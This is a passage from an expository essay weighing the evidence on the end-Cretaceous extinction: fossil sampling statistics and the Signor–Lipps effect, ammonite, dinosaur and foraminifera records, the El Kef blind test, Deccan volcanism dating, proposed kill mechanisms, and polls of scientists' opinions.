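The chance that at least five metres are empty is (1 − p)⁵. The gaps in years in the table are based on 70 metres of rock building up every million years, about the rate in the Spanish and French cliffs where ammonites later became important.

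| Chance of a find per metre | Expected gap | Gap in years | Chance of five or more empty metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 metres | 1,600 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 1 metre | 14,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 9 metres | 130,000 | 59% |
| 2% | 49 metres | 700,000 | 90% |

Anyone who took the last fossils at face value would conclude that these species had died out one by one over 700,000 years.

The large foraminifera at Gubbio are far more common than any species in the table, so their disappearance within a millimetre of the clay was good evidence of a sudden end. Dinosaur fossils, by contrast, are very rare. Dale Russell, who had stressed how few fragments there were, dismissed attempts to prove a slow decline from skeletons. Brysse quotes him as saying, "You cannot study why the dinosaurs died by studying dinosaurs."

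The Signor–Lipps effect does not show that an extinction was sudden, because species that really had died out one by one would leave a similar staggered record. Norman MacLeod complained that many people nevertheless used the effect to cite gradual patterns as support for a catastrophe. He called such local patterns "irrelevant to resolving the controversy". In terms of Bayes' rule, their likelihood ratio is close to one.

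He did think the effect could be tested by estimating how staggered a pattern poor preservation and small samples would produce on their own. Another test is to collect more fossils. If a species survived to the boundary, and a second search as thorough as the first raises the chance of a find from 10 to 19 per cent per metre, the expected gap between its highest fossil and the boundary shrinks from 9 metres to about 4. But if the species died out 9 metres below the boundary, further collecting won't turn up a fossil above that level.

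Gaps in the rock cause the opposite error. Where sediment stopped building up for a time, or water carried it away, species that died out thousands of years apart can all seem to end at one surface. Dingus (1984), in *Effects of stratigraphic completeness on interpretations of extinction rates*, estimated how complete eight of the best-known boundary sections were. The most complete marine section, Caravaca, probably had some sediment from every 10,000-year interval, and the most complete river section, in the San Juan Basin of New Mexico, from every 100,000-year interval. He concluded that geologists probably could not tell an extinction that took 100 years from one that took 100,000. He thought this made it too early to accept a catastrophe, but the same limit applied to claims of a decline over 50,000 years.

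### Ammonites in the Bay of Biscay

Peter Ward of the University of Washington collected ammonites from the sea cliffs at Zumaya in northern Spain. His early finds there stopped well below the boundary, and he took this to mean that ammonites had died out before the impact. He then searched other cliffs along the coast. *Maastrichtian ammonite and inoceramid ranges from Bay of Biscay Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary sections* (Ward, 1988) covers five exposures in Spain and France. By then ammonites had turned up within the last metre of Cretaceous rock at all five.

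A metre of rock there represents some 12,500 to 17,000 years. Ward and MacLeod (1988), in *Macrofossil extinction patterns at Bay of Biscay Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary sections*, report at least seven ammonite species from that last metre across the region. (This is Kenneth MacLeod, not Norman.) In three of the sections, neither the number of species nor the number of fossils dropped markedly before the boundary. Zumaya was the exception: ammonites thinned out over the top 20 metres, and the top 12 metres had yielded only one specimen. From Zumaya alone, Ward would still have seen an apparent decline lasting 150,000 years or more. He changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of a sudden extinction of the ammonites.

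His former co-author at Zumaya, Jost Wiedmann, did not. In *The Basque coastal sections of the K/T boundary*, published the same year, Wiedmann argued that the mass extinction affected only two groups of surface plankton and that ammonites had declined gradually through the late Cretaceous. The number of ammonite species may well have fallen over millions of years. But Wiedmann also claimed that most of the affected groups disappeared long before the boundary, which is hard to apply to ammonites when seven species were still present in the last metre below it.

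Inoceramids, large bivalves that were sometimes a metre across, disappear earlier in the same cliffs. Their shells nearly cover some of the older beds, but Ward and MacLeod found that at least four species vanished over about 40 metres of rock, far below the boundary. Fragments of inoceramid shell also disappear early in deep-sea cores. The Signor–Lipps effect cannot easily explain this, because inoceramids are the most abundant large fossils in these rocks, as MacLeod (1994) points out in *Extinction of inoceramid bivalves in Maastrichtian strata of the Bay of Biscay*. They died out too early for an impact at the boundary to have killed them. More collecting had therefore not made every extinction look sudden.

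Statistics helped with the ammonite species whose last fossils lay lower down. If a species occurs at H levels spread at random over R metres of rock, the distance by which it may have outlived its last fossil has an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of:

R × (0.05^(−1/(H − 1)) − 1)

For ten levels over 50 metres, this comes to about 20 metres, so a species whose last known fossil is 15 metres below the boundary could easily have survived until the boundary formed. According to *Sudden Death*, an article on the cephalopod website TONMO, such analysis showed that even ammonites whose last known fossils lie below the boundary had probably survived to the end of the Cretaceous. Charles Marshall and Ward were more cautious in 1996. They found a major extinction at or near the boundary, but thought that up to nine ammonite species might have died out a little earlier, when sea level fell,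 and that about six more might have disappeared at ordinary rates before that.

### Counting animals in Montana

Peter Sheehan of the Milwaukee Public Museum organized a large survey to test whether dinosaurs died out suddenly or declined slowly. Over three summers, teams of volunteers walked the Hell Creek Formation in Montana and North Dakota and recorded the dinosaur remains they found, including those not worth putting in a museum. Sheehan and his colleagues divided the formation into lower, middle and upper thirds and compared finds only between rocks of the same kind, such as old river channels, because bones survive better in some settings than in others. In 1991 they reported no significant decline in the variety of dinosaur families from the bottom of the formation to the top.

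Each third represents several hundred thousand years, so the count could have missed a decline confined to the last 50,000 years. The small number of families also made it a weak test, so its failure to detect a decline didn't show that there was none. In 1995 Stuart Hurlbert and Archibald argued that the data gave no statistical support for either a sudden or a gradual extinction.

Later collecting narrowed the three-metre gap. Norman MacLeod, in a post from the mid-1990s, already put it at one metre. In 2011 Tyler Lyson and his colleagues described the horn of a ceratopsian, a relative of *Triceratops*, from no more than 13 centimetres below the boundary in Montana. The horn shows that some dinosaurs were still alive during the time the gap covers, though one fossil cannot show how many.

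In Archibald's tally, about half of Montana's vertebrate species survived, which sounds too mild for a catastrophe. In 1992 Sheehan and David Fastovsky separated the species by habitat and found that the losses were concentrated on land, where only 12 per cent of species had survived, compared with 90 per cent in fresh water.

The frogs' survival counted against an impact only if an impact should have killed land and freshwater animals alike. Sheehan and Fastovsky thought freshwater animals could have fared better, because many freshwater food chains depend on dead plant matter, which would have lasted for a while after living plants failed. They drew this hypothesis from the pattern of survival, so the pattern is weak evidence for it. The split between land and freshwater animals is also imperfect. Archibald's list includes five species of sharks and rays from Montana's rivers, none of which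 survived there. On land, only one of eleven marsupial species survived, while the other main group of mammals, the placentals, fared well.

### Extinction in steps

During the 1980s some paleontologists proposed that the extinctions had happened in several steps. Glen, the historian of the dispute, writes that supporters of the impact theory at first more or less dismissed the evidence for steps. As more evidence accumulated, people began to judge theories of the extinction partly by whether they explained the steps. Some supporters then proposed several impacts over one to three million years instead of a single one.

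Proposing additional impacts was a large step to take to explain a pattern that poor sampling can produce. If a falling sea changes the kind of mud at one level, many species can disappear from the local record at that level without dying out elsewhere. The additional impacts also lacked the iridium evidence that had made the original one credible. The long Gubbio profile has only one iridium anomaly, although icy comets might have left little iridium there.

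Foraminifera were better evidence than ammonites or dinosaurs because a handful of mud can contain thousands of them. The best place to study them was El Kef in Tunisia, which geologists had chosen as the world's reference section for the boundary. The boundary clay there is about 50 centimetres thick, compared with the usual four to six, so events that are hard to tell apart elsewhere should be easier to separate.

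Jan Smit and Gerta Keller, who later disagreed about the age of the crater, both studied El Kef and reached different conclusions about the extinction. Smit reported in 1982 that all but one species of planktonic foraminifera had died out at the boundary, probably within 50 years. In *Extinction, survivorship and evolution of planktic foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (1988), Keller found that species disappeared from 25 centimetres below the iridium to 7 centimetres above it. Fourteen species disappeared before the iridium was deposited, so she thought an impact could not have killed them, and about ten survived well into the Paleogene.

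Smit and Keller disagreed partly about the Cretaceous species found above the boundary. Smit thought currents had washed their shells out of older mud and dropped them again. Keller answered that the same small, simple forms turn up there consistently. Keller, Li and MacLeod (1995), in *The Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary stratotype section at El Kef, Tunisia*, add that isotopes in the shells of several species show that they grew in the sea after the extinction. This is a good argument that those species survived, so Smit's figure of a single survivor was probably too low, but it is little help in judging how quickly the other species died.

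The National Research Council's *Effects of Past Global Change on Life* (1995) contrasts El Kef with a deep-sea core, Site 528, where the last and first appearances of species cluster at the boundary. Keller and her colleagues argued that extinctions look sharper in the deep sea because nearly all the deepest sections lack between 60,000 and 500,000 years of sediment from just after the boundary, which would make a drawn-out change appear at a single level. This gap could hide species that survived past the boundary, but it could not hide extinctions that happened before it.

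Figures in the 1995 paper weaken the case for early extinctions. The number of species fell by 69 per cent between 25 centimetres below the boundary and 10 centimetres above it, but the species that disappeared were all rare and together made up less than a fifth of the individual shells. Keller's team saw this as a sign of a limited, selective extinction. However, the Signor–Lipps effect should make rare species in particular seem to die out earlier than they did.

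### The blind test at El Kef

Robert Ginsburg, who refereed the blind test of the Gubbio iridium, also ran one at El Kef. *Blind Sample Test at el Kef* (Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure. In 1992 staff of the Tunisian geological survey dug trenches about a metre deep to reach fresh rock. They took 60 samples, one every five centimetres near the boundary and every 25 farther away, and sent portions to Ginsburg in Miami. He had six samples, three from below the boundary and three from above, distributed to four experienced specialists, who were not told where each came from.

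The four specialists disagreed about which species the samples contained, as summarised in *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera* (Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues, 2018). Each counted between 45 and 59 species in the Cretaceous samples, and only 16 species names appeared on all four lists. They had prepared their samples in different ways and picked out different specimens, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement was over names and how much came from differences in what each person had seen.

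Both sides said the result supported them. Each specialist recorded some species disappearing before the boundary, and Keller's team called the patterns "remarkably similar" to those she had published in 1988. Smit pooled the four lists and found that species missing from one specialist's list for the highest Cretaceous sample appeared on another's, as one would expect if they were rare but still alive. Pooling is the better way to determine whether a species was present, because one correct identification is enough and a failure to find it proves little. But pooling works only if all four specialists used the same name for the same species, and the test had shown that they often did not, so one wrong identification could make a species that had already died out appear to be still alive.

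The test was also less blind than the one at Gubbio. Specialists in foraminifera are trained to date rocks by their fossils, so they could probably tell which samples came from above the boundary, while a chemist cannot tell by looking at a powder how much iridium it should contain. Somebody evidently objected, because later in 1997 *Marine Micropaleontology* published a response from Ginsburg, *Not so blind El Kef test; reply*.

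Al-Sabouni and colleagues later tested how consistently researchers name species under easier conditions. They asked 21 researchers to identify the same two sets of 300 shells of living species, either under a microscope or from photographs. One set had been sieved to leave out more of the small shells. All the researchers agreed on only an eighth to a quarter of the shells, depending on the test. Under the microscope, the average researcher matched the most common answer for 77 per cent of the set with fewer small shells and 69 per cent of the other. Researchers trained in the same tradition agreed more often. Ginsburg had deliberately used people from different traditions at El Kef, which was fair to both sides but made a clear answer less likely.

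Classification also affects the apparent timing of the extinction, because dividing the same shells into more species makes each species rarer, so more of them seem to disappear early. Keller accused Smit of lumping species together, and she was right that he had identified only about a dozen kinds of Cretaceous foraminifera at Caravaca where others listed 51. But her finer divisions would also have made the extinction look more gradual. Arenillas and colleagues (2000), in *An independent test of planktic foraminiferal turnover across the Cretaceous/Paleogene (K/P) boundary*, later took a position between the two, finding a catastrophic mass extinction at El Kef with possible survivors. Keller kept to her view, and in *The end-Cretaceous mass extinction in the marine realm* (2001) she dated the start of the final decline of many marine groups, including the ammonites, to the last 500,000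 years of the Cretaceous.

### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

Paleontologists still dispute whether dinosaurs were flourishing when the asteroid struck. In 2021 Fabien Condamine and colleagues modelled how the number of species in six dinosaur families changed over time, and concluded that the families had been losing species since about 76 million years ago, ten million years before the impact. Such models try to correct for missing fossils, but their conclusions depend on how well the correction works, and much of the evidence comes from North America.

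Christopher Dean of University College London and his colleagues examined that problem in 2025, using about 8,000 North American fossils from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous. They borrowed a method that ecologists use for animals that are easy to miss. It treats repeated searches of an area as repeated chances to find a group, and estimates separately how many areas the group lived in and how likely a search was to detect it. If a group lived in a share q of the areas, and each search of an occupied area has a chance p of finding it, the share in which k searches will record it is:

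q × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Suppose a group lives in half of all areas and people search each area five times. If each search of an occupied area has a 30 per cent chance of finding the group, they will record it in about 42 per cent of areas. If that chance drops to 10 per cent, they will record it in only about 20 per cent, although the group is as widespread as before. Dean's team found a similar pattern in four major groups of dinosaurs. The share of land these dinosaurs occupied stayed fairly steady towards the end, while the chance of detecting them fell, largely because less rock of the right age is exposed and accessible. This weakens the evidence for a decline but does not refute Condamine, since a family can remain widespread while losing species.

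In October 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues added evidence from a second region to a debate that had relied heavily on Hell Creek. They used argon dating and magnetic reversals to date dinosaurs from the San Juan Basin in New Mexico to between about 66.4 and 66.0 million years ago. The Berkeley team had predicted in 1980 that earlier magnetic dates from this basin would prove wrong. Robert Butler and Everett Lindsay confirmed this in 1985, when they found that the rock had picked up some of its magnetism after it formed.

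The New Mexico dinosaurs included *Alamosaurus*, a giant plant-eater unknown at Hell Creek. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert said the study challenges the idea that the same dinosaurs lived across the continent, and suggests that they were diverse in each region until they abruptly died out. If so, counts from Montana alone had missed part of their variety. The same expert listed short-term patterns of extinction among the study's weaknesses, noting that the Deccan eruptions began around 300,000 years before the boundary. The fossils could come from any time in the last 400,000 years of the Cretaceous, so they cannot show whether dinosaurs were still doing well after those eruptions began.

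## Did the impact cause the extinction by itself?

The Deccan Traps volcanoes erupted before and after the asteroid struck, so a sudden extinction at the boundary does not show that the impact alone was enough to cause it. In 2010, scientists who agreed that a large asteroid had hit Yucatán still held three different views of its effects.

The first view is that the impact was enough to cause the extinction. Schulte, Alegret and 39 colleagues (2010), in *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*, drew on evidence from more than 350 boundary sites. The ejecta layer thins with distance from Chicxulub, which suggests a single source. They found no sign of another large impact in the last million years of the Cretaceous. Because the extinctions begin at the ejecta layer around the world, they concluded that the Chicxulub impact triggered them.

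Their main argument against the volcanoes was that they released sulphur much more slowly than the impact. They estimated that the impact released 100 to 500 billion tonnes within minutes, while the Deccan eruptions released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes a year. At those rates, the eruptions would have taken 200 to 10,000 years to release as much as the impact.

Dewey McLean, an American geologist, and Vincent Courtillot, a French geophysicist, had argued since the 1980s that the eruptions were the main cause. Their side could point to other extinctions. According to *Mantle plumes link magnetic superchrons to phanerozoic mass depletion events* (Courtillot and Olson, 2007), each of the four most recent large mass extinctions coincided with a flood basalt, an outpouring of lava on the scale of the Deccan Traps. By contrast, the K–Pg extinction is the only one that most scientists attribute to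 an impact. Gerta Keller, who thinks Chicxulub came too early to matter, told Achenbach that it had killed "not a single species".

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Hull, Bornemann and colleagues (2020) point out in *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* that most flood basalts of the past 200 million years did not raise extinction rates. They also note that Chicxulub was probably the largest impact of the past 500 million years, so we can infer little about its effects from smaller impacts that were harmless.

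The third view is that both causes acted together. J. David Archibald, who had argued for a gradual extinction in 1981, and his co-signatories replied to Schulte's review in *Science* later in 2010. They thought the extinction had several causes, including the impact, the eruptions and a falling sea level. Keller argued in a separate letter that the eruptions could have harmed the climate as badly as the impact.

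The three views lead to different expectations:

| | Impact alone | Mainly eruptions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Extinctions begin at the ejecta layer everywhere | Extinctions follow the eruptions, some well before the ejecta | Some losses before the ejecta, most of them at it |
| Temperature | Sudden cold lasting years to decades | Long warming broken by short cold spells, worst when species died | A climate already under strain when the asteroid struck |
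| Survivors | Species that could shelter, lie dormant or live on dead matter | Unspecialised species that could tolerate a changing climate | As for the impact, but with fewer from groups the eruptions had weakened |

The timing of the extinction is stronger evidence for the impact than for the eruptions, because the eruptions lasted about 700,000 years. If the extinction were unrelated to both and equally likely to happen at any time in a 100-million-year period, it would have about a 1 in 140 chance of falling during the eruptions. It would have about a 1 in 1,850 chance of falling within 27,000 years of the impact, roughly the precision of the 2013 argon dates. Once the impact is known, the overlap with the eruptions also adds little evidence that they contributed, because the asteroid struck while they were under way and anything it killed would have died during them too.

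### When did the lava erupt?

A volcanic cause would be more convincing if an unusually large burst of eruptions had come just before the extinction. In February 2019, *Science* published two sets of dates for the lavas of the Western Ghats, the mountains where the Deccan sequence is most complete.

In *U-Pb constraints on pulsed eruption of the Deccan Traps*, Schoene, Eddy and colleagues dated the eruptions using zircon, a mineral that takes in uranium as it crystallises and then accumulates lead as the uranium decays. Basalt seldom contains zircon, so the team searched mostly in the reddish layers between lava flows, where ash from more explosive eruptions seems to have settled. Of 141 samples, 24 had enough crystals to date. The team found four pulses of eruption, each lasting 100,000 years or less. The second ran from about 66.1 to 66.0 million years ago, and they estimated a probability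 of about 90 per cent that it began tens of thousands of years before the extinction. The team, which included Keller, took this as support for the view that both the impact and the eruptions contributed.

Sprain, Renne and colleagues, in *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, used argon dating on feldspar from the lava itself. They found almost continuous eruption for 991,000 years, with no separate pulses. They also placed the boundary lower in the pile of lava, with about 124,000 cubic kilometres below it and 435,000 above:

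435,000 / (124,000 + 435,000) ≈ 78 per cent erupted after the extinction

The boundary could lie somewhat higher within the uncertainty of the dates, but even then more than half of the lava came afterwards.

*State shift in Deccan volcanism at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Renne, Sprain and colleagues, 2015) suggested that the impact changed the way the volcanoes erupted, perhaps by shaking the magma chambers beneath them. In 2019, a graph with a mislabelled axis led many readers to think the argon dates showed that eruptions had sped up when the asteroid struck. The graph showed the total volume of each group of lava flows, not the volume per year, and the later groups were bigger.

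Schoene, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of Deccan Traps eruption rates using geochronologic data*, applied the same statistical analysis to both sets of dates. Schoene had a stake in the result, though Sprain had by then acknowledged the labelling error. The two sets agreed well on when the eruptions began and ended, and neither showed a speed-up caused by the impact. The argon dates were too imprecise to confirm or rule out the four pulses. The main disagreement was over where in the lava the impact belongs, and therefore how much had erupted before it. Another widely used age for the argon standard would make all the argon dates about 200,000 years younger, so the two methods may agree less well than they seem to.

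If the pulses are real, they weaken Schulte's argument about speed. From the magnetism of the lava, other researchers had inferred that some groups of flows, each perhaps more than 50,000 cubic kilometres, erupted within decades to centuries. Hull and colleagues estimate that the whole province released 3,200 to 8,500 billion tonnes of sulphur with about 500,000 cubic kilometres of lava. If the gas came out in proportion to the lava, one such group would have released:

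(3,200 to 8,500) × 50,000 / 500,000 = 320 to 850 billion tonnes of sulphur

Hull and colleagues use a figure of 325 billion tonnes for the impact, so a single group of flows might have matched it. Spread over a century, the flows' output would be 3 to 9 billion tonnes a year, far above the highest rate Schulte and colleagues allowed for.

But one of these enormous groups of flows belongs to the last of the four pulses, about 400,000 years after the boundary, and no mass extinction accompanied it. The later eruptions are an imperfect comparison because the most vulnerable species had already died out. The first pulse came before those species died out, and it did not cause a mass extinction either.

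### What the ocean recorded

Volcanic sulphur dioxide forms a haze of fine droplets that cools the planet, but rain removes it within years of an eruption ending. Volcanic carbon dioxide warms the planet for thousands of years, long enough to leave a record in deep-sea mud. One such record is in the shells of foraminifera, which contain less of the heavy isotope of oxygen when they grow in warmer water.

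Hull and colleagues combined temperature records of this kind from around the world, on land and at sea. They found that the planet warmed by about 2°C late in the Cretaceous, after the eruptions began, and cooled again before the asteroid struck. How much carbon dioxide that took depends on how strongly the climate responds to it:

warming = warming per doubling × log₂(new level / old level)

The team assumed that each doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 3°C and that the level started at 600 parts per million. Under those assumptions, carbon dioxide would have had to rise to about 950 parts per million to cause about 2°C of warming.

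The team then used a computer model of carbon in the air and sea to test five timetables for the release of volcanic gas. Two fitted the temperature record reasonably well, one with 87 per cent of the gas released before the impact and the other with half before and half after. A large pulse of gas just before the impact would have warmed the planet across the boundary, and the records show no such warming. Releasing most of the gas afterwards gave too little warming before the boundary and too much after it. A steady release made temperatures climb right up to the boundary. Hull and colleagues concluded that only the impact coincided with the mass extinction. They also proposed that later eruptions warmed the planet so little because the loss of so much plankton changed the ocean's chemistry, allowing it to absorb more carbon dioxide.

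This is compatible with either of the 2019 timetables for the lava, because magma can lose gas underground without erupting. Sprain and colleagues had noticed that the largest climate changes came during the smallest eruptions. They concluded that either the volcanoes did not cause those changes or the amount of lava is a poor guide to the amount of gas. If the second explanation is right, better dates for the lava cannot settle how much harm the eruptions did.

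The ocean record is also limited because deep-sea mud builds up too slowly to record a cold spell of a few decades. Hull's team therefore had to infer the timing of sulphur releases from the warming caused by carbon dioxide, and could have missed a burst of sulphur shortly before the impact. The team also left out a record from fish remains at El Kef because they thought the extinction had distorted it. Sprain and colleagues cite a warming of about 5°C after the extinction, which they say others attribute to the impact.

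Supporters of a volcanic role have looked for other traces. *Mercury levels support volcanic role in end-Cretaceous extinction* (Goldbaum, 2016) reports high levels of mercury in boundary rocks at Bidart in France, which researchers linked to the Deccan eruptions. Mercury can help show when volcanoes were active. Nobody disputes that they were active around this time, but how many species they killed is still an open question.

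### Dust, sulphur and acid

A kill mechanism is the process by which an impact or eruption would have killed organisms. In 1980, the Berkeley team proposed darkness caused by dust. Once photosynthesis stopped, the animals that ate plants and plankton would have starved, followed by their predators. Large land animals would have died while smaller ones lived on insects and rotting plants, and forests could have regrown from seeds and roots. Some direct evidence for darkness comes from a site in New Zealand, where a thin layer full of fungal spores was laid down before ferns recolonised the land, as one would expect if fungi had fed on dead forests while there was too little light for plants.

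However, most dust is too coarse to stay in the air for long. By 2010 the best estimate for silicate dust finer than a thousandth of a millimetre was 0.01 to 0.1 billion tonnes. The Berkeley team had calculated that the boundary layer contained about 6,400 billion tonnes of clay, so even the higher estimate was less than one part in 60,000 of that mass. Schulte and colleagues thought this was too little dust to cause a catastrophic winter by itself.

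Sulphur became the leading explanation for the cold. The asteroid struck rock rich in sulphates, and the sulphur gas this released would quickly have formed a haze that blocked sunlight and cooled the surface by up to 10°C for years or decades. Soot from organic matter in the target rock could have darkened the sky further. The deep ocean would have stayed much warmer, which helps explain why the climate recovered fairly quickly.

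Sulphur would also have fallen as acid rain, along with nitric acid formed from nitrogen in the air. Plankton with shells of calcium carbonate, which acid dissolves, suffered much heavier losses than plankton with shells of silica or organic material. This pattern is consistent with acid damage, but Schulte and colleagues did not think there was enough acid to acidify whole oceans, although it would have affected surface waters. They gave more weight to each group's ability to survive a short crisis. Some of the surviving plankton, for instance, could form cysts and lie dormant until conditions improved.

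Dust then regained support as a cause of the extinction. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2022), in *Another one bites the dust*, used an unusually thick boundary deposit in North Dakota to work out what the impact had put into the air. Pim Kaskes told SciTechDaily that the team sampled the topmost millimetre of the boundary layer, where the last dust to fall should be, and found much finer grains than earlier climate models had assumed. According to Deccan Herald's *Dust might have snuffed out the dinosaurs*, the version of the study published in 2023 estimated that such dust could have stayed in the air for up to 15 years and that photosynthesis might have stopped worldwide within two weeks.

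### Death by heat

Heat kills much faster. Some of the vaporised rock condensed into spherules, which fell back into the atmosphere all over the world. Friction with the air heated them, and they radiated some of that heat towards the ground. In 1956, Max de Laubenfels had already blamed the extinction on brief, intense heat, but he had hot winds in mind and no spherules as evidence.

In 2010 Schulte and colleagues relied on a model in which this heat was too weak to ignite wood, except perhaps near the crater, though it could still have injured animals in the open. They attributed the soot at the boundary mostly to coal and oil in the rock that the asteroid hit, which removed much of the case for worldwide forest fires.

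In July 2026 Brandon Johnson of Purdue University and his colleagues argued in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Biogeosciences* that earlier calculations had missed the effect of fine dust. Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth* explains that in their model the dust let almost no heat escape to space, so much more of it reached the ground. Johnson says in Nautilus' *Dinosaurs may have been literally charbroiled after the asteroid impact* that animals received 17 times the heat radiation dose certain to kill a human. The heat was enough to ignite grass and pine needles, and perhaps wood. Without the dust, it would have killed some dinosaurs but probably started few fires. Johnson told Popular Science that most of the killing might have been over in an hour or two.

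Geological evidence has not yet confirmed this. Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, a paleontologist at University College London quoted by Christopher Plain in *The Debrief*, says a record of global wildfires may exist but "we just don't have it so far". The model fits the pattern in Montana, where most freshwater species survived and most land species did not, since water would have protected animals from the heat. But starvation in the dark explains the same pattern, because freshwater food chains can run on dead plant matter, so the pattern hardly favours either explanation. A dose that high would also have killed almost every animal in the open. The land animals that survived, including the ancestors of today's birds, would have needed to shelter in soil or water, or to be somewhere the heat was weaker.

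Heat at the surface cannot account for the losses at sea either. Hull and colleagues note that researchers usually blame heat, cold and lack of food for the deaths on land, but acid and the failure of photosynthesis for those in the ocean. Heat and darkness could also have acted together, because the fine dust that trapped heat for an hour could have blocked sunlight for years afterwards. The 2026 paper therefore supports darkness as a cause as well as heat.

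### Can a cause be certain when its mechanism is not?

Since 1980 the leading explanation for the cold and darkness has changed from dust to sulphur and partly back to dust, while the hypothesis of worldwide fires has lost favour and regained it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Asteroid strike confirmed as dinosaur killer* compared the situation in 2010 to a murder inquiry in which investigators have found the weapon but still understand little of what happened.

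The changes weakened the extinction claim less than one might expect, because its strongest evidence is timing. Species disappear at the ejecta layer whether darkness or heat killed them. Bretz's critics made a related mistake when they rejected his flood because he had no source for the water. The gravel bars were evidence of a flood wherever the water came from.

Having several possible mechanisms also makes it more likely that at least one of them was deadly enough. Suppose that there are five, each with a 40 per cent chance of having been able to cause a mass extinction on its own. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one could have done it is:

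1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The five mechanisms are not fully independent, however. The amount of fine dust affects the darkness, the cold and the heat, so an error about the dust would weaken all three. If the five were either all right or all wrong, the probability would still be only 40 per cent.

The mechanism matters more for the claim that the impact was enough by itself. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Deccan eruptions, so the only way to estimate it is to calculate how dark, cold or hot the impact made the Earth and how much of that living things could survive. Forber and Griffith similarly distinguish the claim that the impact caused some of the extinctions, which they consider well supported, from the claim that it caused nearly all of them. It is therefore reasonable to be very confident that the impact triggered the mass extinction and less confident that it would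 have done so without the eruptions.

### Where agreement stands

Most scientists now accept that an impact triggered the extinction. Ars Technica's *Study* (2026), reporting the new work on heat, called an impact the most widely accepted explanation of the trigger but described a "fierce debate" over how it killed. Most people in that debate agree about the cause.

There is less agreement about whether the volcanoes contributed. Schoene's team thinks they probably did, while Hull's found that their main effect on the climate had passed before the asteroid struck. *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions*, a conference paper from 2025, uses small shifts in the direction of Earth's magnetic field to time the lava flows at Matheran in western India, and finds that eruptions there came roughly every 3,000 years. Schoene and colleagues wrote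 in 2019 that sulphur could keep the planet cold for thousands of years only if the gaps between eruptions were a few decades long. If the Matheran result holds for the lavas nearest the boundary, volcanic winters would have been brief, with long periods of recovery between them.

Keller remains the best-known scientist to reject the extinction claim outright. Her position requires the impact to have happened too early to have caused the extinction, which the 2013 argon dates make very hard to defend. The view that the eruptions had already weakened some species does not depend on an early impact, and it is the more serious challenge to the idea that the impact acted alone.

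## Who changed their minds, and when?

Most paleontologists rejected the extinction claim in the mid-1980s, but by 2010 Keller was unusual in rejecting it. Nobody polled Earth scientists in 1980, so there is no baseline. The evidence for how opinion changed afterwards comes mainly from five polls that Brysse compared, the last of which she ran herself.

Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki ran the first survey of scientists' views on the impact hypothesis in 1984. Malcolm Browne of the *New York Times* polled vertebrate paleontologists at their annual meeting a year later, and the dinosaur specialist Peter Dodson reported a vote at a symposium in Alberta. Cyril Galvin, an engineer, handed out questionnaires at four scientific societies in Washington in 1996.

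| Poll | People polled | Question | Answers | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Nitecki, 1984 | 627 paleontologists and other geoscientists | Which of four statements is closest to your view? | Impact caused the extinction 16.4%; impact, but another cause 31.1%; no impact 20.7%; no mass extinction 10.0% | 136 chose none of the four |
| Browne, October 1985 | 300 people at a vertebrate paleontology meeting | What killed the dinosaurs? (similar choices) | Of 118 who took part: impact 4%; impact, but another cause 43%; no impact 10%; no mass extinction of vertebrates 27% | 182 did not take part; 18 more gave no answer |
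| Dodson, June 1986 | 50 people at a dinosaur symposium | Did dinosaurs die out gradually or in a catastrophe? | Gradually 38; catastrophe 4; undecided 1 | 7 absent or abstained |
| Galvin, late 1996 | 159 people at four meetings, 12 of the respondents paleontologists | Was there a significant impact? Did it cause the extinction of dinosaurs? | Paleontologists only: all 12 accepted an impact; on the cause, 6 yes, 4 no, 2 gave two answers | 87 did not respond |
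| Brysse, 2002–03 | 25 volunteers from an email list for vertebrate paleontologists | What caused the extinction? (any number of causes) | Earthly causes followed by an impact 72%; impact alone 20%; unsure, or doubted a mass extinction 8% | Unknown, since only volunteers received the survey |

Brysse calculated the 1984 percentages from the published tables and included the 136 people who chose no statement. Without them, the figures are 21, 40, 26 and 13 per cent. James Powell's book on the dispute gives 24, 38, 26 and 12 per cent, a difference too small to matter, though Brysse could not reproduce his figures from the published paper.

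The differences between groups in the 1984 poll matter more. These percentages count only the people who chose a statement:

| Group | Chose a statement | Impact caused it | Impact, another cause | No impact | No mass extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to *Paleobiology* | 119 of 172 | 24% | 56% | 8% | 12% |
| British paleontologists | 85 of 118 | 13% | 38% | 32% | 18% |
| German paleontologists | 109 of 113 | 15% | 26% | 42% | 17% |
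| American geophysicists | 52 of 82 | 50% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
| Polish geoscientists | 108 of 122 | 19% | 45% | 30% | 6% |
| Soviet geoscientists | 18 of 20 | 11% | 39% | 22% | 28% |

In 1984, the year Bohor published the shocked quartz and seven years before geologists identified the crater, about 61 per cent of the people who chose a statement accepted an impact, but only 21 per cent thought an impact had caused the extinction. The true share who accepted an impact may have been higher, because someone who denied the mass extinction could still have believed in an impact.

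The geophysicists were far more willing than the paleontologists to blame the impact, but discipline alone does not explain the disagreement. German paleontologists were five times as likely as *Paleobiology* subscribers, most of whom were also paleontologists, to deny that any impact had happened.

### How far the polls can be trusted

None of the five surveys used a random sample, and no two had both the same question and the same kind of respondents. The difference between Browne's 4 per cent and Brysse's 20 per cent is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

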